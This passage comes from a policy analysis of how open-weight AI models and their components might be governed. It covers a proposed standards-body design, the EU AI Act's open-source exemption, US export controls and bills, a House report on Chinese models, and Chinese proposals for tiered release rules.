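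Some evidence supports the argument about defence. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) cites an attack on Hugging Face, whose staff turned to open models after closed ones could not help them respond. The incident shows that a filter can fail the people it is supposed to protect, but one case cannot show whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall.

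Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he had never wanted a ban. He wrote that criminals would ignore it and that it would mostly protect American companies from competition. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but he wants the government to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. His main example is biology. An advanced model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years, so giving everyone the same model would favour the attacker.

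Both sides oppose a ban and accept that nobody can recall published weights. They disagree mainly about when protection should begin. Amodei has the better argument about open-weight models that could help someone start a pandemic. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense when a maker can withdraw its product, but the first such model would demonstrate the harm too late. The letter is more persuasive about cybersecurity, where defenders can use a model to find and fix flaws. A standard could therefore set separate limits for each kind of harm, as DeepSeek's policy already does.

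Neither text covers separate components in much detail. The letter calls for more public datasets but does not address whether some are dangerous, and Amodei's tests would apply to complete models.

### What each group wants

The Next Web pointed out that closed developers would gain customers if governments restricted open weights. That is a reason to check their safety claims, but not to dismiss them. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and they signed the letter. Open developers have the opposite interest, since every required test delays a release and costs money. They also know more than anyone about how people adapt models after downloading them.

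Chipmakers benefit when more companies run their own models. Shepard (2026) noted in *Fortune* that wider use of open-weight models could increase sales for companies like Nvidia, which helped lead the campaign for the letter. Security researchers want capable models that do not refuse to analyse an attack, but some also want time to fix flaws before everyone else gets the same tools.

The organisations with the most experience of defining components have also taken sides. The Linux Foundation signed the letter and joined a security alliance with Nvidia. In September, the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backed calls for the United States to develop more open models. Both organisations would be valuable members of a standards body, but people who favour restrictions might not accept either as a neutral host.

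For poorer countries, free weights can be the cheapest way to get a model that works in local languages, and strict vetting may shut their scientists out. But these countries also have less money to recover from a cyberattack or an epidemic, so they may not all want fewer restrictions. The OSI made an unusual effort to include them. It hired a firm to contact groups such as women's data-science networks in Africa, moved meetings online after complaints, and used a charitable grant to pay for outreach. Nine of the 32 working-group members were listed under African countries, but all nine were in the BLOOM and OpenCV groups, and none were in the Llama 2 and Pythia groups. Representation therefore depends on which decisions members take part in as well as how many members there are.

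### A possible process

The following design draws on these cases and on the earlier ones from biology and software security:

| Part | Rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 18 paid seats, with six for companies and three for poorer countries | Volunteers with rich employers can attend more meetings |
| Conflicts of interest | Members declare their funding and do not vote on their employer's releases | EleutherAI's staff helped assess EleutherAI's model |
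| Evidence | Developers submit a list of components and test results, and independent reviewers see confidential parts in a secure environment | OSI volunteers could not find documents, and DeepSeek keeps its safety margins in internal files |
| Voting | Two-thirds of those voting must approve each rule, with combinations as well as single components on the ballot | The OSI's threshold moved with the average, and its members could not vote on combinations |
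| Appeal | A separate panel decides within 30 days, before any disputed publication | Bernstein had no deadline or court for his encryption licence |
| Review | Reference models every three months, rules every year, and both after a serious incident | Open-weight models catch up within months |
| Enforcement | Hosting platforms and large customers require proof that the developer followed the process | Self-reported claims about safety are hard to check |

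Closed developers, open developers, and chip or cloud companies would each have two of the 18 seats. Nine of the other 12 seats could go to security and biosecurity experts, researchers from universities and open-source communities, and groups that represent the public, with three seats for each. If all 18 members vote, a rule needs 12 votes to pass, so seven members can block it. The six company members could therefore neither pass nor block a rule on their own. The other 12 could, in theory, adopt a rule that no developer considers workable, so at least one of the four developers' representatives should also have to support it.

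Votes can be close even under a two-thirds rule. The 12 to 6 vote by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) on Fouchier's paper would only just have passed, and the board was right to publish the minority's reasons. Developers could use such reasons to see which new evidence might change the result.

Outsiders as well as developers should be able to appeal. A company can appeal if the rules make it withhold a harmless dataset, but a biologist should also be able to object before the company publishes a dangerous one. If the appeals panel misses its deadline, a low-risk component should be released, but one that could complete a seriously dangerous set of components should stay private until the panel decides.

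Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's training code this month and its data next month, and to keep the weights private. The members might approve the code and the data if they considered each separately. Under the voting rule here, they would also have to consider both together, including how much it would cost someone to rebuild the model. If the cost is low, they could allow the training code and send the most sensitive data to a secure environment.

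### Capture, delay and absent developers

The most common objection to such a body is that the largest companies would capture it. They have the best experts and can afford full-time staff. Closed developers might also support expensive tests because small open developers could not pay for them. A limit on company seats helps, but members without their own experts would still depend on what the companies told them, so the body would need money to commission its own tests. Models that are clearly weaker should also be exempt from testing, so that a university with a model like Olmicro does not have to pay for tests whose results everyone already knows. Amodei says recent industry proposals share this approach.

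Open-source communities could also capture the process. If nearly all the participants come from these communities, they may treat any restriction as a failure. This is one reason to reserve seats for biosecurity experts, who had no obvious place in the OSI's working groups.

Another objection is that committees are too slow. The OSI took more than two years to produce a definition, while Moonshot published its weights only 12 days after opening an API. Yet the OSI mainly regretted moving too fast in places. Some companies had no time to agree on an official position, and others gave up because the process seemed too open-ended. A standards body could avoid some of these problems by not ruling on every release. Its members would set the red lines and test methods once a year, a small technical team would update the list of reference models, and developers would apply the rules themselves.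 The body would rule only on appeals and on releases near a red line.

Developers that don't take part are much harder to deal with. If a company ignores the standard, hosting platforms and cautious customers can refuse its model, but it can still publish the weights on its own website. Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would suffer from them too. That is a plausible place to start, because DeepSeek's policy already covers biological risks and a joint standard would not be an entirely new idea to the company.

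The members would also need to agree in advance on how to respond when an outsider publishes something beyond a red line. If the standard lets members match the release, one developer outside the agreement can end the limit for everyone. If it does not, members will lose customers to that developer, and some may leave the agreement. A temporary ban on matching the release, with a review after perhaps three months, would give defenders some time and let members see whether the new model is as dangerous as the tests predicted.

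## Laws that already treat components differently

A developer that doesn't adopt a voluntary standard must still obey the law wherever it does business. No law in the EU, the United States or China sets release terms for each component according to its danger. The EU comes closest, because its AI Act eases the duties of developers that publish certain components. The United States has no general rule on who may publish weights, and Chinese proposals for such a rule have not become law.

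### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine offenders a year later. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these duties. *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

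A model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). Karpathy's microgpt falls far below the training threshold. Evo 2 would normally not qualify either, because it generates DNA sequences. The Act's duties for general-purpose models may therefore not apply to a biological model, however hazardous it is.

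A developer has to meet three conditions to qualify for the open-source exemption:

- It publishes the weights, information about the architecture, and information about how to use the model, including its limitations.
- Its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and share the model.
- It does not charge for any of this.

Training data and training code can stay private, so a model can qualify without meeting the Open Source AI Definition. The guidelines accept licences that require credit, or that require people to share modified versions on the same terms, but not licences that forbid commercial use or cap the number of users. A developer may sell optional support but can't require a purchase to get the weights.

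A licence may qualify for the exemption and still restrict uses that would seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate. A licence that bans weapons development could therefore qualify, but one that bans commercial use, like the licence for AlphaFold 3's weights, would not.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Model with the exemption | Model with systemic risk, under any licence |
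|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documents to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

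The two duties that remain for exempt models both concern data. The Act's preamble explains that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about what a developer trained on or how it complied with copyright law.

### The training-data summary

Developers write the summary using a template that the Commission published in July 2025. The first of its three parts identifies the model and gives the approximate size of the training data for each type of content. For text, the ranges are less than one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and more than ten trillion.

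In the second part, the developer names the large public datasets it used and describes any licensed, user and synthetic data. It also lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content each supplied. Smaller companies can list fewer. If another company's publicly available model generated some of the data, the developer names that model. Thinking Machines would therefore have to mention Kimi K2.5 in a summary for Inkling. The third part explains how the developer respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

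The summary is enough for a newspaper to find out whether a developer scraped its site heavily, but it doesn't identify individual articles. It is much less useful for judging hazards. The filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance* could have almost identical summaries, because they drew on the same sources and most of the text the filter removed was legal. A safety auditor would learn nothing from the summaries about the filter's error rate or the filtered model's performance.

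### Olmo passes and Llama fails

Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think, for example, meets all three conditions of the test. Ai2 published the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, and it charges nothing for the model. The Apache 2.0 licence allows use, modification and sharing, including for commercial purposes.

Ai2 also has to stay clear of the systemic-risk category. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. At Ai2's price of $2 an hour, the $2.98 million cost of training corresponds to 1.49 million hours on H100 processors. One H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for training, so the total cannot exceed

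1.49 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁴.

That is about half the threshold, and the real figure is lower because no training run uses its processors at full capacity. The real figure is still well above 10²³, so Olmo is a general-purpose model without presumed systemic risk, and it gets the exemption. Ai2 would owe only a copyright policy and a summary of data it has already published in full. A non-profit could also argue that it isn't releasing the model as part of a commercial activity, and then even these duties might not apply.

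Meta's Llama 3.1 405B does not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, for two reasons. Its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate agreement. Its training computation also exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A common estimate is six operations per weight per token, which gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵. Switching to Apache 2.0 would therefore remove only the first obstacle. Meta has until August 2027 to comply with the Act because it published the model before August 2025.

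### Why models with systemic risk lose the exemption

The exemption rests on the idea that people can inspect an open model. Inspection doesn't reduce the harm that a highly capable model could do, and the Act's preamble adds that compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open release. The same testing duties therefore apply to open and hosted models. These duties don't forbid a developer to publish the weights, but a developer that can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level would struggle to justify publishing them.

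Training computation is an imperfect way to identify these models. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is under the threshold even though R1 was one of the strongest open-weight models of its time. The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a larger one has none. Both processes take time, and published weights spread within hours.

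The voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, also uses open models as a baseline. It exempts a model from the security measures if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But each stronger open release then reduces the protection required for other developers' weights, much as it moves DeepSeek's tiers.

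Someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties only after a substantial modification. Under the guidelines, this generally means using more than a third of the original training computation, which for Olmo 3.1 Think would be about $1 million of computing. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost at a few thousand dollars for the latest model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), the Chinese company that makes GLM. So the people most likely to make an open model dangerous would not normally take on a provider's duties, though other laws would apply to any crimes they committed with it.

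The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, in a package known as the digital omnibus. They mainly concerned the timetable and rules for high-risk AI systems, and would not change which components an exempt developer must publish.

### The United States from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, the NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open-weight models yet. It recommended that officials monitor the risks by collecting and evaluating evidence, and stay ready to act if the evidence warranted it.

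Besides making the usual comparison with closed models and existing tools, the NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for large models than for those with fewer than 10 billion weights and came from future releases. But the NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another.

The report recognised a serious weakness in its advice. Researchers mostly study public models, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after the dangerous model has been released. For example, people could already download GLM 5.3 when Epoch AI described the test of its Firefox attacks.

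The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for some trusted recipients. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how the new entry on the export control list, 4E091, excluded weights that a developer had published. An American company would have needed a licence to send such a model's weights privately to a laboratory in Brazil, but not to post the same file publicly.

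This followed the usual treatment of published information in US export law, and the weights of leading closed models were the more valuable secret. As a safety rule it made little sense, because it was strictest about the release that would reach the fewest people. It also ignored training data and code. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and that no equivalent has replaced it.

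The government has since controlled particular models by direct order. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 available to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The order treated access to a hosted model as an export even though the weights stayed on the company's servers. Anthropic has since released newer models to the public, including Claude Fable 5.2.

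The order made the models unavailable almost at once, but no order could do the same to GLM 5.3. A policy that can only be enforced against hosted models most burdens the developers that kept the ability to monitor users and withdraw access. That gives developers an incentive to give up that ability, which is odd for a government worried about misuse.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that by December the administration was in effect already approving advanced models before release. A White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

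### Three bills in Congress

Three proposed federal laws would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised bill from Representative Trahan | Senator Schiff's bill, announced 3 December | Discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
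| Approval before release | No licensing system, but the government could block a dangerous model | Required for advanced models | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Other main feature | No binding federal safety standards | Resembles the administration's current practice | Covers internal use, and makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |

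Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. It is also the only one with support from both parties, though only one Republican backs it. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would start after 18 months. That is two to four times the current lag of four to seven months between open-weight models and the best closed ones in cybersecurity, so open-weight models could match today's best closed models before the measures start. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. The proposal also includes civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

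All three bills regulate models, and Hashim and colleagues describe no separate release terms for data, training code or checkpoints in any of them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act did single out weights. It would have required large developers to publish a framework covering both the cybersecurity of their weights and their decisions about deployment and internal use, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Cybersecurity rules protect weights from theft but don't determine when the owner may publish them.

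The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", which might include computing power or data. But a limit on what a company uses in training would not obviously stop the company from publishing a dangerous dataset.

Suppose an American developer withheld the weights of a dangerous model but published everything needed to train it again. An approval system for models would have no release to approve. If a second company subject to the same law retrained the model, the regulator could block its release. But if that company were abroad, the regulator would have missed its only chance to act.

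An earlier bill was more explicit about components. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would have required developers to give the government their code, training data, weights and architectural details on request. They could not have deployed a covered model without taking part, and the bill counted an open-source release as deployment. Without that definition, a developer could argue that it had only published a file. But the bill listed the components so that officials could inspect them, and did not set different conditions for publishing each one.

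A licensing system for weights might also face the free-speech objections that programmers raised against the encryption rules.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that American companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

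The chairmen compare the trend to the spread of Huawei network equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. They think AI models will be harder to remove because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

Their recommendations fall into five groups: build American alternatives, find out which Chinese models organisations are running, share information about threats and improve defences, penalise the illicit extraction of American models' capabilities, and agree on lasting rules with allies. The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). None of these recommendations is binding. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source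 AI race* (The Star, 2026) reported that a separate bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones had advanced in September.

The report's security evidence is serious. It cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. It also describes break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China together with a DeepSeek model. The attack combined agent software with model weights, and a rule about the weights alone would not have covered the tool.

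Country of origin is a poor measure of this danger. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would give a criminal the same help, while a Chinese model that sorts customer complaints gives almost none. Origin matters more for the chairmen's other concerns, such as hidden behaviour, political influence and dependence on a supplier that may change its terms. A rule addressing those concerns would still have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Cheung and Wang count more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen. Inkling is even harder to classify, because an American company trained its weights partly on text from a Chinese model.

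Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban based on a model's origin "a terrible idea", but argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. This position fits the evidence better than a ban does, though a US law could impose such duties only on developers within its reach.

### Proposals in China

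China has laws for AI services, but none that classifies open-weight models by danger. Its 2023 rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and require providers to use training data from lawful sources. The rules cover companies that publish model weights for people to run elsewhere in much less detail.

In May 2026, the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable at which Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed three tiers. Cheung and Wang describe them:

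| Type of technology | Chen's proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Developers file information with a regulator and can publish |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment |
| Core technology that affects national security | No open release in principle, or only a limited one under strict control |

Chen's tiers cover open-source technology in general, so they could include training code or data. The proposal does not explain how a regulator would sort a bundle of components, or what would move a component from the first tier to the second. Each tier also combines two goals. A model may be strategic because it would help criminals or because it gives Chinese companies an advantage, and these reasons call for different tests.

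Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, has proposed a list of models whose weights developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help people work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, and any whose weights could help them find flaws in computer systems. The first category targets a rare and extreme harm. Taken literally, the second would cover nearly every capable coding model, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which both solved more than 80% of Moonshot's hacking tasks. It would also deprive defenders of the same tools. A workable list would need a threshold, and probably a comparison with models that people can already download.

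China's Commerce Ministry has moved closest to official action. It met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to a July 2026 Reuters report cited by Cheung and Wang. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. None of this had become legislation when Cheung and Wang wrote in August. Chinese companies have continued to publish strong models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. DeepSeek's December release policy is voluntary.

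Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could stop open-weight releases, so it must not have considered any of them an unacceptable risk yet. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, customers and influence abroad. Because American models are usually ahead, Chinese officials may also expect to see new dangers appear in the United States first, in time to block a similar Chinese release. That plan requires a lag long enough for officials to act. It would also fail if a danger came from a model's openness, because American companies would be less likely to encounter that kind of danger first.

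Security can also be a reason to publish weights. Cheung and Wang point out that government bodies, banks and the military can run an open-weight model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. But these institutions could get the same weights through a private agreement, so this is a better argument for access to weights than for public release.

Webster expects that a demonstration of AI-assisted work on a pathogen could change the government's mind. Even then, he thinks officials might require filtered training data or stronger refusals instead of banning open weights.

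### What triggers control, and which components escape it

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What triggers it | Treatment of published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | General-purpose use, with more duties for systemic risk | Fewer duties, unless the model has systemic risk |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Withdrawn | Training computation and closed weights | Exempt |
| Three US bills | Proposals | Frontier capability or scale | The government could block a dangerous model |
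| House chairmen's report | Recommendations | Chinese origin | Barred from some government and infrastructure uses |
| Chen's tiers | Proposal | Strategic importance and national security | Freely available, assessed or withheld |
| Huang's list | Proposal | Help with weapons or finding software flaws | Banned for listed models |

Openness has opposite effects in these measures. It can reduce a developer's duties in the EU and would have removed the need for a licence under the Diffusion Rule, but for Huang it makes a dangerous model unacceptable. The EU's approach is easier to defend than the Diffusion Rule's because the EU doesn't extend the lighter duties to open models that pose systemic risk.

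Most of the measures do not regulate other components. Someone could publish reinforcement-learning environments for hacking without becoming a provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act, because environments are not a model. The Act also exempts people who publish tools and components under an open-source licence from a duty to help the makers of high-risk systems that use them. Copyright and privacy law can restrict a training dataset, but neither depends on whether the data could teach a model to design a virus.

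A rule for finished models could also miss checkpoints saved before safety training. A law could easily close this gap by defining the model to include every usable version of its weights. That definition would not cover distillation from a hosted model's outputs. The House chairmen want to punish illicit distillation, but a penalty can't remove capabilities from weights that are already public.

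### When the file comes from another country

The AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU, and the Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as offering it there. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market can become responsible instead. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but for open weights this would remove the official download and leave thousands of copies in circulation.

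A fine matters much less to a company without European customers. The exemption from appointing a representative makes small foreign developers harder to contact, but it is a sensible saving for them and does not cover models with systemic risk.

Export controls are even less suited to incoming files, because they regulate what leaves a country. American officials have therefore discussed sanctions and making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Khawam argues that controls can still work at chokepoints. Plausible ones include hosting platforms, cloud providers and government contractors, which have addresses, assets and customers. Pressure on them could keep most American businesses from using a very large model.

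A US ban would do much less to stop a determined criminal. The French company Mistral once released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users send pieces of a file to one another. The NTIA notes that BitTorrent's designers meant to keep any one party from controlling it. A ban could then leave honest companies, including defenders who want to test their own systems against the model, without a model that attackers still had.

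The government of the country where a developer is based has the best chance of preventing a release, because it can act before publication. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a Chinese limit on the most dangerous weights would do more to keep them out of circulation than any American or European rule. That limit could fail if it restricted only foreign access, because a leak from any Chinese institution that received the model would make it available abroad.
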